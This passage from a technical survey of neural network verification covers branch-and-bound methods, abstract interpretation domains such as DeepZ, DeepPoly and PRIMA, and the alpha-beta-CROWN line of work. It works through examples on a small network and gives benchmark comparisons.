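Even so, the rough score worked well on image networks. On MNIST problems that the MILP encoding could solve within 100 seconds, Reluplex, Planet and the variant that rebuilt all its triangles timed out every time. BaBSR also beat the MILP encoding on a network with 4,804 neurons. On a smaller version with 1,226 neurons, BaBSR was much faster on easy problems but slightly slower on the hardest ones, perhaps because its estimates get worse after many splits. The MILP encoding clearly did best on artificial networks whose neurons were strongly correlated, where BaBSR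 did badly. Fixing one neuron in such a network also restricts many others, but BaBSR's score assumes that they stay the same.

A more accurate rule, called strong branching, computes the actual bounds for every possible split and takes the best. It is far too slow for networks with thousands of neurons. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to imitate it. The graph network takes the network being verified as input and picks a neuron to split. It roughly halved both the number of cases and the running time compared with the best hand-written rule, and a version trained on small networks also worked on larger ones. A bad choice by the learned rule can't make a proof unsound, because the bounds still have to prove the property in every case. But training the graph network takes a lot of computation.

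De Palma and colleagues got similar results without training. Their rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), uses BaBSR-style scores to pick at most two candidates from each layer. It then computes fast bounds for both cases of each candidate and chooses the neuron whose worse case has the best bound. For either neuron in the example network, this calculation would give limits of 2 and 3, showing that one of the two cases doesn't improve.

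### Bounds from a GPU

BaBSR still called Gurobi for every case, which took most of the running time on large networks. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020), Bunel, De Palma and colleagues replaced Gurobi with a solver that can run on a GPU.

Their method splits the network between layers. Each ReLU's input gets two copies, one computed by the layer before it and one used by the ReLU. The copies may differ, but the calculation adds a term equal to their difference times a multiplier. In the example network, the problem splits into the same three parts as with DeepMind's method. The solver relaxes each ReLU to its triangle, where the highest value is always at one of the three corners, so it only compares three numbers. With a multiplier of 0.5, the corners at z1 = −2, 0 and 2 give 1, 0 and 1, and the bound on y is again 3. The solver then adjusts each multiplier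 based on the difference between its two copies and repeats the calculation.

On deeper networks, DeepMind's method needs additional Lagrange multipliers for the ReLUs, whereas the decomposition keeps each ReLU layer together with the linear layer after it. De Palma and colleagues prove that with the same multipliers, the decomposition's bound is always at least as tight. With the best multipliers, both methods reach only the triangle bound, so the decomposition's advantage is that it gets there faster.

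The calculations resemble a neural network's forward and backward passes, so a GPU can handle hundreds of cases at once using existing training software. As with DeepMind's method, the solver can stop early and still give a valid bound, and each new case can start from the Lagrange multipliers of the case it was split from.

### What each change was worth

De Palma and colleagues tested the changes on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 robustness problems each. The table gives the average time and number of cases per problem, with a timeout counted as one hour.

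| Bounds and splitting rule | 3,172 neurons | 6,244 neurons | 6,756 neurons, more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, BaBSR's rule | 1,352 s, 7,014 cases | 1,237 s, 2,737 cases | 783 s, 848 cases |
| One-pass bounds on a GPU, BaBSR's rule | 2,418 s, 725,628 cases | 3,043 s, 736,415 cases | 2,055 s, 382,353 cases |
| Decomposition on a GPU, BaBSR's rule | 809 s, 166,478 cases | 499 s, 80,704 cases | 207 s, 18,140 cases |
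| Decomposition on a GPU, learned rule | 634 s, 92,904 cases | 275 s, 25,337 cases | 88 s, 3,959 cases |
| Decomposition on a GPU, FSB | 546 s, 85,434 cases | 247 s, 20,324 cases | 32 s, 1,702 cases |

Replacing Gurobi made verification between 1.7 and 3.8 times as fast, even though the new bounds were looser and the search needed many more cases. Speed alone was not enough, however. The one-pass bounds, which took the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's, were so loose that the search timed out on 53% to 84% of the problems. (The developers of alpha-beta-CROWN later made this kind of bound much more useful by including the split constraints in it.)

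The splitting rule mattered about as much as the solver on the smallest network and considerably more on the deepest. The last two rows come from a slightly different set-up, in which BaBSR's rule took 823, 524 and 234 seconds, so FSB was about 1.5, 2.1 and 7.3 times as fast. Lu and Kumar chose the robustness distances so that the problems were neither trivial nor impossible for BaBSR, and the gains may differ on a more typical mix of problems.

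The complete system, BaDNB, also saves time by computing the bounds on hidden neurons only once, at the start. De Palma and colleagues report that it cut average verification times by a factor of up to 50 compared with earlier complete verifiers.

### Tighter bounds from an active set

Lagrangian decomposition still solved the triangle relaxation, so it could not overcome the convex relaxation barrier. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) used the tighter relaxation that treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it. This relaxation proves the example property without any splits, and it adds a constraint for almost every subset of the neuron's inputs.

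A neuron with 100 inputs would have about 10^30 of these constraints, far too many to write down. But finding the one that the current solution violates most takes time only proportional to the number of inputs. The Active Set solver starts with the triangle constraints, optimizes their dual variables for a while, adds the most violated constraint for each neuron, and continues. It runs on a GPU, and its bounds are valid at every step. The same paper's Saddle Point solver uses less memory because it doesn't store a growing set of constraints. Both gave better bounds than standard solvers in about a tenth of the time.

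These extra constraints still apply to one neuron at a time. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues criticised Lagrangian methods for ignoring how neurons depend on one another. They kept the decomposition but described each layer's values with a zonotope, a symmetric shape that preserves some of these dependencies, and reported bounds that were tighter and faster to compute.

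### Branch and bound after OVAL

OVAL-BaB, the verifier the group built around these methods, is not among the thirteen tools Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. Branch and bound itself is much more widely used. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the winner that year, combines branch and bound with its own bounds, and its developers cite the Oxford work. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, also runs branch and bound on GPUs.

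Other researchers have extended the method beyond ReLU. A sigmoid, unlike a ReLU, doesn't consist of two straight pieces that can be separated, so *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) lets the verifier choose where to divide a neuron's input range and uses a new shortcut to estimate the resulting bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* treats FSB as a special case of lookahead branching, since FSB tries one level of splits on each candidate before choosing.

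## Abstract interpretation at ETH Zurich, from 2018

Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich came to neural networks from program analysis, the branch of formal methods for finding errors in code without running it on particular inputs. The group's library, ELINA, contains fast implementations of numerical domains. A domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or polyhedra, that abstract interpretation uses to describe all the values a program's variables could have at a given point in the program.

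In 2018 Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Vechev and colleagues presented AI2, which treats a network as a program. Multiplying by weights and adding are ordinary assignments, and a ReLU is the statement "if z is below 0, set z to 0". A program analyser typically handles an if-statement by splitting the shape at the condition, running each branch on its own part, and then covering both results with one new shape. This last step is called a join. In the example network, z1 runs from −2 to 2. One branch turns the negative part into 0, the other leaves the part from 0 to 2 unchanged, and joining the results gives the range from 0 to 2.

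With boxes as the domain, abstract interpretation is interval bound propagation, and it gives the familiar upper bound of 4 on y. But the domain can be replaced without redesigning the rest of the analyser, so the group could look for better shapes.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number that can vary between −1 and 1. Two neurons can depend on the same varying number, so a zonotope can represent how their values vary together. Multiplying values by weights and adding them causes no loss of precision. Joining two zonotopes is harder because their union is rarely a zonotope.

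DeepZ, which Gagandeep Singh, Gehr and colleagues published later in 2018, avoids the join by using a formula for the whole ReLU. For an unstable neuron, it takes the upper line of Planet's triangle and a parallel line through the origin, and allows any output between the two. In the example network, the upper line is 0.5z + 1 and the lower one is 0.5z, so the output is 0.5z + 0.5 + 0.5e, where e is a new number between −1 and 1. The calculation goes as follows:

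1. The inputs are x1 = e1 and x2 = e2.
2. The first layer gives z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2.
3. The ReLUs give 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3 and 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4.
4. Adding these gives y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, which runs from −1 to 3.

The upper bound is better than the 4 from intervals because e2 cancels in the last step. The lower bound is worse than the interval bound of 0. At z = −2 the lower line allows an output of −1, which no ReLU can produce, but the two lines must be parallel to form a zonotope.

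### DeepPoly and back-substitution

DeepPoly (2019), by Singh, Gehr, Markus Püschel and Vechev, drops the requirement for parallel lines. It bounds every neuron from below and above, both with numbers and with linear expressions in terms of earlier neurons. For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is again the triangle's upper line. The lower expression is either 0 or z, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. In the example network the areas are equal, and the calculation below uses 0.

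DeepPoly then finds the upper bound on y by back-substitution, replacing each neuron with its expression until only inputs remain. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, describe a version that also computes a number at every step and keeps the smallest:

1. Start with y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). Each ReLU is at most 2, so y is at most 4.
2. Replace each ReLU with its upper line, which gives y ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 2. Both z1 and z2 are at most 2, so the limit is still 4.
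3. Replace z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 − x2, which gives y ≤ x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3.

Each ReLU is at least 0, so the lower bound on y is 0. The arithmetic is much the same as in Wong and Kolter's backward pass, including the switch to lower lines for negative coefficients. CROWN, which American researchers developed independently, is nearly equivalent to DeepPoly.

DeepPoly's bounds are not always tighter than a zonotope's. Suppose the network outputs y − x1, which it could do if a connection carried x1 past the ReLUs.

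| Domain | Range of y | Range of y − x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | −1 to 5 |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepPoly with a lower slope of 0 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 2 |
| Exact answer | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The zonotope has a better lower bound on y − x1 because its expression for y contains x1, which cancels. DeepPoly's lower bound for y is the constant 0, so x1 does not cancel. A lower slope of 0.5 would give y ≥ x1 and solve the problem, but DeepPoly allows only slopes of 0 and 1.

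The two domains also differ in running time. Zonotope analysis takes only one forward pass, although every unstable neuron adds a generator. DeepPoly starts a new back-substitution from every layer, and each step is a matrix multiplication. For n layers of N neurons, DeepPoly's work grows in proportion to n² × N³.

### Relaxing several ReLUs together

DeepZ and DeepPoly both relax each ReLU separately, so the convex relaxation barrier limits their precision. Singh, Püschel, Vechev and a colleague addressed this in 2019 with kPoly, which relaxes small groups of ReLUs jointly.

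In the example network, z1 + z2 is 2·x1 and z1 − z2 is 2·x2, and both lie between −2 and 2. The possible pairs (z1, z2) therefore form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Separate relaxations ignore the diamond and allow the whole square around it, including the impossible corner (2, 2). The best joint upper bound on the diamond is:

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2

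The inequality can be checked one quadrant at a time. If both z1 and z2 are positive, it reduces to z1 + z2 ≤ 2. If only z1 is positive, it reduces to z1 − z2 ≤ 2, and if only z2 is positive, it reduces to z2 − z1 ≤ 2. If neither is positive, it reduces to z1 + z2 ≥ −2. All four conditions hold everywhere in the diamond. Since (z1 + z2)/2 equals x1, y is at most 1 + x1 and therefore at most 2, which is the exact maximum, obtained without branching.

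Computing such constraints means solving a convex hull problem, which is finding the smallest convex shape around a set of points. A group of k ReLUs has k inputs and k outputs, so the shape has 2k dimensions, and the work for an exact hull grows exponentially with k. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard hull algorithm takes several minutes for a single group of four ReLUs. The number of possible groups is also large, with 161,700 groups of three in a layer of 100 unstable neurons.

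PRIMA, kPoly's successor, reduces this computation in several ways. It uses only some of the groups of neurons, usually groups of three, and limits how much they overlap. For each group, it bounds the inputs and their sums and differences, which for two neurons gives an octagon like those in program analysis. It then splits this region by the sign of each input, applies the exact ReLU in each part, and joins the parts, adding one output at a time. Program analysers handle if-statements similarly, but PRIMA's join is much more precise. PRIMA's first author, Mark Niklas Müller, is not the Christoph Müller who led the GPU work.

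PRIMA computes the join approximately. It converts the hull problem into its dual, where it has to find the points that two shapes share. Missing some of these points makes the dual shape too small and the original one too large, so the result is still sound. On one small network, this method was about 200 times as fast as computing exact hulls for groups of three, and only slightly less precise.

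The table compares PRIMA with kPoly on the first 1,000 test images for each network. The last column is an upper limit on how many of those images could be robust, and the times are averages per image.

| Network | Neurons | Proved by kPoly | Proved by PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 510 | 441 in 307 s | 510 in 159 s | 842 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 506 in 464 s | 624 in 395 s | 911 |
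| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 399 in 86 s | 446 in 13 s | 482 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 459 in 346 s | 483 in 176 s | 613 |

DeepPoly verified only about 16% of the images on the smallest network. Even PRIMA's joint relaxation left 332 of that network's images undecided, so it can't replace a complete verifier.

PRIMA also works for smooth activations. On a tanh network with 900 neurons, it proved 52 of 100 images robust, compared with 18 for DeepPoly, but it took 183 seconds per image, compared with DeepPoly's 0.4. Müller and colleagues also tested it on a network with more than 100,000 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle. When every input could change by up to 2/255, the guaranteed range of angles was 16.5 degrees wide on average, compared with 19.6 with DeepPoly.

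### Training with a domain

The group also used its abstract domains to train networks. DiffAI, by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), uses a domain to propagate a region around each training image through the network, then trains the network to reduce the worst loss possible within the resulting shape. Wong and Kolter took the same general approach with a dual program, and DiffAI with boxes is close to DeepMind's interval training.

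The choice of domain affects how training changes the network. In the earlier variant of the example network, with z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2, the interval bound on y was 2 + 2w. The zonotope bound is 2 + w, so training with intervals pushes w down twice as strongly. Training with a looser domain can therefore make a network easier to verify, but it may also remove more of what the network has learned.

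In 2020, Mislav Balunović and Vechev combined certified and adversarial training. Their method searches the relaxation of a hidden layer, instead of only the actual inputs, for the worst point, then trains the later layers on that point.

### ERAN, GPUPoly and rounding

The group collected its verifiers in an open-source tool called ERAN, short for ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks. Users can choose DeepZ for speed, DeepPoly for better bounds, or kPoly or PRIMA for joint constraints. ERAN can also pass bounds to a linear or mixed-integer solver, so it was never purely an abstract interpretation tool. PRIMA's results on small networks partly depend on such a solver, because it tightens the bounds in the second ReLU layer with the same sort of mixed-integer encoding that Imperial's group used.

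GPUPoly is DeepPoly rewritten for graphics processors. Its developers avoided PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, after finding that existing PyTorch versions of similar methods ran out of memory on medium-sized networks. In a convolutional network, each neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so GPUPoly stores and multiplies only the coefficients for that patch. It also stops back-substituting for a neuron as soon as it has proved that the neuron is stable. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, the median time was 4.5 milliseconds with GPUPoly, compared with 309 seconds with DeepPoly on a CPU.

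Müller and colleagues verified the largest network, which had almost a million neurons, in a median of 34.5 milliseconds per image. Their results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images show that verification time depended heavily on how the network was trained.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Largest change | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
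| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

Networks trained with DiffAI have few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can stop early on most neurons. But these networks misclassified more than 60% of the images. On the more accurate ResNet18, GPUPoly needed over six minutes per image and could handle only tiny changes to the image.

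GPUPoly's treatment of rounding shows the group's background in program analysis most clearly. GPUPoly borrows a technique that Antoine Miné published in 2004 for finding floating-point errors in ordinary programs. It stores every coefficient as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. It also widens each term of a sum slightly to allow for a network that adds its numbers in a different order. This method doubles the memory GPUPoly needs, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out standard matrix libraries, which don't round this way.

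Few other tools account for floating-point rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several others as assuming exact real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. Experience with numerical program analysis seems to explain the ETH group's care over rounding better than a background in formal methods alone, since Marabou and NeuralSAT also come from formal methods.

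Murray also tested how useful GPUPoly's guarantee is in practice, on five fully connected image classifiers. ERAN normally runs GPUPoly in double precision, and the guarantee then covers networks that also run in double precision. In that setting, GPUPoly proved exactly the same images robust as it would have with real arithmetic. It proved fewer when the guarantee had to cover single precision, the format Murray wanted to certify. On MNIST, the share of images that were both proved robust and correctly classified fell from 97% to 90%, and on the other four networks it fell from between 41% and 74% to at most 0.02%. The rounding allowances grow with every step of back-substitution, the procedure that makes DeepPoly precise.

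Murray compared GPUPoly with his own certifier, on networks trained to suit certifiers like his. That may have disadvantaged GPUPoly, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to almost zero, since GPUPoly did well on the same networks in double precision.

### MN-BaB

By 2021, branch and bound on GPUs had become a strong competitor. PRIMA computed better bounds for each problem, but it relied on a slow CPU solver and could not split the problems it failed to prove. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), Ferrari, Müller and colleagues combined the two approaches in a complete verifier called MN-BaB.

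MN-BaB adds PRIMA's constraints to back-substitution by means of Lagrange multipliers. In the example network, let g be the multiplier for the joint constraint. For any g between 0 and 1, y is at most (1 − g) times the old bound, x1 + 2, plus g times the joint one, x1 + 1. This simplifies to:

y ≤ x1 + 2 − g

At g = 0 the limit is 3, as with DeepPoly. At g = 0.5 it is 2.5, which already proves the property, and at g = 1 it is 2. As in DeepMind's method, every value gives a valid bound, and MN-BaB improves the multipliers step by step on a GPU.

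MN-BaB also uses the multipliers in branching, to choose which neuron to split. A large multiplier means that the bound depends heavily on that constraint, so neurons in such constraints score higher. MN-BaB then divides each neuron's score by the estimated computation needed for the new bounds. Splitting a neuron in a late layer often takes less computation, because the bounds for earlier layers stay the same.

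The table gives the share of images proved robust and the average time per image. The first two rows use 1,000 images each, and the last two use 100 each. Alpha-beta-CROWN later developed from Beta-CROWN. Beta-CROWN's figures in the first two rows come from its developers' own paper.

| Network | ERAN | Beta-CROWN | MN-BaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 73.2% in 38 s | 71.6% in 46 s | 70.3% in 26 s | 73.2% |
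| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 48.2% in 128 s | 50.3% in 55 s | 51.5% in 37 s | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet6-A | 45% in 115 s | 52% in 263 s | 55% in 171 s | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet8-A | 11% in 363 s | 18% in 497 s | 23% in 371 s | 70% |

Ferrari and colleagues were surprised that ERAN, with its MILP solver, could decide every image on the small MNIST network, and they concluded that such networks had become too easy to be good benchmarks. MN-BaB did best on the harder networks. Its reported gain of up to 28% appears to come from ResNet8-A, where it verified 23 images instead of 18 and almost half of the 100 images remained undecided.

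The joint constraints reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on the two ResNet6 networks studied in detail. Average times fell much less, partly because each case took longer and many problems still timed out. On ResNet6-A, adding the constraints to a search with BaBSR's splitting rule raised the number of proofs from 42 to 47 and cut the average time from 247 to 213 seconds.

MN-BaB runs on PyTorch, so by 2022 the group was using much the same software as the machine-learning groups. Standard PyTorch routines don't round outward as GPUPoly does, so MN-BaB probably lacks GPUPoly's floating-point guarantee.

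### Where the domains are used now

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight entrants, and neither ERAN nor MN-BaB is among them. Ladner and colleagues list no tool from ETH Zurich for 2026. ERAN still runs, but Murray had to add two missing lines to ELINA's build files and set the right type of graphics chip before he could compile GPUPoly. Research software tends to need small repairs like these when nobody updates it regularly.

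Other groups have adopted the domains in tools such as Marabou and nnenum. The latter, from Stony Brook University, already used zonotopes and added DeepPoly-style bounds in 2024. Research on joint relaxation also continues, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

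## Alpha-beta-CROWN and the groups that built it, from 2018

Alpha-beta-CROWN has won VNN-COMP every year since it first entered in 2021. It combines two lines of work that started in 2018. Machine-learning researchers around Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh were looking for fast ways to bound a network's output, while Suman Jana's computer security group at Columbia University wanted to rule out inputs that an attacker could exploit. The two groups were writing papers together by 2020.

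### Fast-Lin and CROWN

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents Fast-Lin, a method that searches for the largest distance from an input within which it can prove that a classifier's answer will not change. Fast-Lin encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, the same pair that DeepZ uses, and then uses back-substitution to find a linear bound on the network's output in terms of its inputs. If the bound proves robustness at one distance, Fast-Lin tries a larger one. If not, it tries a smaller one.

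On small networks, Fast-Lin proved distances about a third to a half of the exact ones from Reluplex, but it was more than 10,000 times as fast. On larger networks, methods that solved linear programs usually gave distances within about 10% of Fast-Lin's and took between 33 and 14,000 times as long. Weng and colleagues also showed that some loss of precision is unavoidable for fast methods. When distance is the sum of the changes to all inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true one for networks with n neurons, unless NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

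Tsui-Wei Weng was at MIT, and Zhang and Hsieh were at the University of California, Davis, though both had moved to UCLA by the end of 2018. The three then worked with researchers from IBM, where Zhang had been an intern, to let the two lines have different slopes. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) named the resulting method CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but chooses a lower slope of 0 or 1 by the same smallest-area rule as DeepPoly, with 1 in a tie. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the change increased the average proven distance by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and the average time from 9 to 17 seconds.

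CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. If a neuron's input can be negative or positive, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it on the right, while the lower line starts at the right end and touches it on the left. CROWN finds the points where the lines touch the curve by binary search. It took only about 20% longer on these networks than on ReLU networks.

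The new slope rule isn't always better than Fast-Lin's. For y − x1 in the example network, it gives a lower bound of −1, as DeepPoly does, while Fast-Lin's slope of 0.5 gives 0, the true minimum.

### ReluVal and Neurify

The Columbia group treated verification as a security problem. In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) imagine an attacker who can choose an aircraft's speed and angle of approach within certain limits, and who looks for a combination that makes a second aircraft turn the wrong way.

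Their tool, ReluVal, propagates symbolic intervals, the formulas that VeriNet also uses, instead of using an SMT solver. In their example, a network calculates a steering angle from the distance d to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach a, between 1 and 5. One neuron computes 2d + 3a, another computes d + a, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals bound the output between 0 and 22, which doesn't prove that it stays below 20. But both neurons are always active here, so symbolic intervals simplify the output to d + 2a, which lies between 6 and 16.

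For an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the formula with plain numbers, so its first upper bound on the example network is still 4. It then halves the range of the input that seems to influence the output most and analyses each half separately, on different processor cores if available. On average it was 200 times as fast as Reluplex. On an eight-core machine, it took less than four hours to prove a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days.

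ReluVal halves input ranges, which works poorly on images, so its successor, Neurify, splits unstable neurons instead. It starts with those that have the largest gradient and checks both cases with a linear programming solver. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced Neurify in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. It also keeps formulas for unstable neurons, using the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin. They described Fast-Lin as concurrent work but argued that harder properties were difficult to settle with such bounds alone. Neurify uses these bounds mainly to find the neurons worth splitting, and rounds them outward to guard against floating-point errors. It was on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal.

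By late 2018, then, the two groups had nearly the same bounds, and Columbia had put a search around them.

### Bounds for any network

At first, researchers had to derive and program CROWN-style bounds by hand for each new kind of network. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, compare this to the time before automatic differentiation, when people had to derive gradients themselves. Kaidi Xu, then at Northeastern University, and Zhouxing Shi, then at Tsinghua University, worked with Zhang and Hsieh on auto_LiRPA, a library that automates the derivation for PyTorch models.

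The auto_LiRPA library represents a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications and ReLUs. Each operation has a rule for turning a linear bound in terms of its result into one in terms of its inputs. The library applies these rules backward from the output, processing each operation only after all the operations that use its result. If several operations use the same value, it adds up their coefficients for that value.

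This addition matters when a connection skips a layer. Suppose again that the example network outputs y − x1. Bounding the two parts separately gives upper bounds of 3 for y and 1 for −x1, or 4 in total. Working backwards, auto_LiRPA gets y ≤ x1 + 2 from the ReLUs and −x1 from the skip connection. The x1 terms cancel, leaving an upper bound of 2.

The same procedure works for Transformers and other complicated architectures. It can also bound the effect of replacing words with synonyms or changing a network's weights instead of its inputs. Xu and colleagues also used the bounds in training. Earlier methods needed too much computation for data sets with many classes, but a technique called loss fusion made training about 100 times as efficient and allowed certified training on Tiny ImageNet.

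### Alpha, or choosing the slopes

The lower line of an unstable ReLU gives a sound bound at any slope from 0 to 1. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore used gradient ascent to improve the slopes instead of choosing them by rule. Shiqi Wang and Jana from Columbia were coauthors, so the paper brought the two groups together.

In the example network, let a1 and a2 be the slopes for the two neurons. Then y is at least a1·(x1 + x2) + a2·(x1 − x2), and the lower bound on y − x1 is:

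−|a1 + a2 − 1| − |a1 − a2|

CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a bound of −1. Lowering both to 0.8 improves the bound to −0.6, and lowering them to 0.5 gives 0, the exact answer. A real network has one slope for every unstable neuron, or several if different bounds use different slopes. PyTorch computes the gradients automatically. The optimisation may miss the best slopes, but it can stop at any time with a valid bound.

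In deeper networks, the bounds on later neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so better slopes can also make the later triangles thinner. A linear programming solver must treat the neuron bounds as fixed. Xu and colleagues found that optimised slopes could therefore give tighter bounds than the linear programs in existing verifiers, and compute them 10 to 100 times faster. Verifiers still need splitting to get past the convex relaxation barrier.

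### Hundreds of cases at once

Bound propagation, like Oxford's Lagrangian decomposition, lets a GPU handle many branch-and-bound cases at once, because each case needs the same matrix multiplications with slightly different numbers. Xu and colleagues processed 200 or 400 cases at a time, depending on the network.

They tested this on robustness problems that the Oxford group had used for its own verifiers. The table gives the results for the deepest of the three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem.

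| Bounds | Splitting rule | Average time | Average cases | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 2,855 s | 365 | 54.0% |
| Linear programming | Learned, from Oxford | 1,846 s | 196 | 18.4% |
| Lagrangian decomposition on a GPU | BaBSR | 230 s | 6,721 | 4.4% |
| Optimised slopes on a GPU | BaBSR, adapted to batches | 82 s | 1,439 | 1.6% |

Linear programming with BaBSR took almost 8 seconds per case, whereas optimised slopes took less than 0.06. The new verifier examined four times as many cases and still finished 35 times as fast. The GPU explains only part of this speedup. Lagrangian decomposition was even faster per case, but it needed more than four times as many cases as the optimised slopes. A separate analysis by Xu and colleagues also found that optimising the slopes was crucial. On the hardest problems for the smallest network, however, decomposition took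 about as long as optimised slopes (628 seconds compared with 634).

However, when the search splits a neuron, the method computes bounds with that neuron fixed as active or inactive but does not enforce the condition that makes it so. When z1 is at most 0, for example, the method sets ReLU(z1) to 0 but still allows inputs for which z1 is positive. Even after splitting every neuron, the search can be left with impossible cases that it cannot close. To remain complete, the verifier called a linear programming solver when the number of open cases reached 12,000.

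### Beta, or remembering the splits

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) closed this gap by giving each split its own multiplier. By then Zhang was at Carnegie Mellon University, where Zico Kolter joined the work. Kolter had developed one of the first convex certificates with Eric Wong.

Suppose a later part of the network computes x1 + 2·x2, and the search is in the case where z1 = x1 + x2 is at most 0. If the bound ignores this condition, both inputs can be 1 and the upper limit is 3. But within this case, subtracting b·(x1 + x2) can never lower the expression as long as b is 0 or more, because x1 + x2 is negative or zero. The maximum of the following expression over the whole square is therefore a valid limit:

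x1 + 2·x2 − b·(x1 + x2) = (1 − b)·x1 + (2 − b)·x2

| Multiplier b | Expression | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 + 2·x2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 | 2 |
| 1 | x2 | 1 |
| 3 | −2·x1 − x2 | 3 |

With b = 1 the limit is exact, because x1 = −1 and x2 = 1 satisfy the condition and give 1. As with the slopes, a few steps of gradient ascent on a GPU are usually enough to find good values.

The multipliers can also reveal impossible cases. In the Venus example, where x1 ranges only from 0.5 to 1, the two neurons cannot both be inactive. If the search tries this case and gives both splits the multiplier b, the upper limit on x2, for example, becomes the maximum of x2 − b·(z1 + z2) = x2 − 2b·x1, which is 1 − b. This limit decreases without bound as b grows, so the verifier can rule out the case whatever property it is checking.

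Beta-CROWN gives the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits when the neuron bounds are fixed and the multipliers are optimal. If it improves the neuron bounds at the same time, its bound can be tighter. Wang and colleagues report that beta-CROWN was up to 1,000 times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. They also proved more images robust than SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, in about a thousandth of the time, by stopping the search early and using the worst bound among the remaining cases.

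### Cuts, curves and clipping

Later additions mainly reduce the number of cases. One approach uses cuts, like those Venus passes to Gurobi. GCP-CROWN instead includes the cuts in bound propagation by attaching multipliers to them, much as beta-CROWN does with splits. This lets the GPU use the cuts, but they still have to be generated, at first by a mixed-integer solver.

BICCOS, which the team added for the 2024 competition, gets its cuts from cases the search has already closed. In the example network, closing the case where neuron 1 is inactive gives a cut that makes neuron 1 active, the same fact that NeuralSAT learns as a clause. BICCOS can also run several searches in parallel and share their cuts. A second search that starts with neuron 2 shows that neuron 2 must be active too. Together, the two cuts leave only y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This proves the property without further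 splits.

On larger networks, a closed case usually depends on several neurons, and BICCOS tries to drop the choices the proof did not need, as Planet does with its conflict clauses. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which has its roots in machine learning, thus uses one of the main techniques of SAT solvers, expressed as linear constraints. According to Brix and colleagues, BICCOS also removed the need for an external mixed-integer solver to generate cuts for large networks.

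GenBaB extends the search to functions other than ReLU. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* lists sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU among them, as well as the multiplications inside Transformers and a problem in planning electricity flow through a grid. For example, the product of two numbers between −1 and 1 is 0 when both are 0, but a linear upper bound that holds over the whole range must be at least 1 there. If the search splits the first number's range at 0, linear bounds on each half can be exact at that point.

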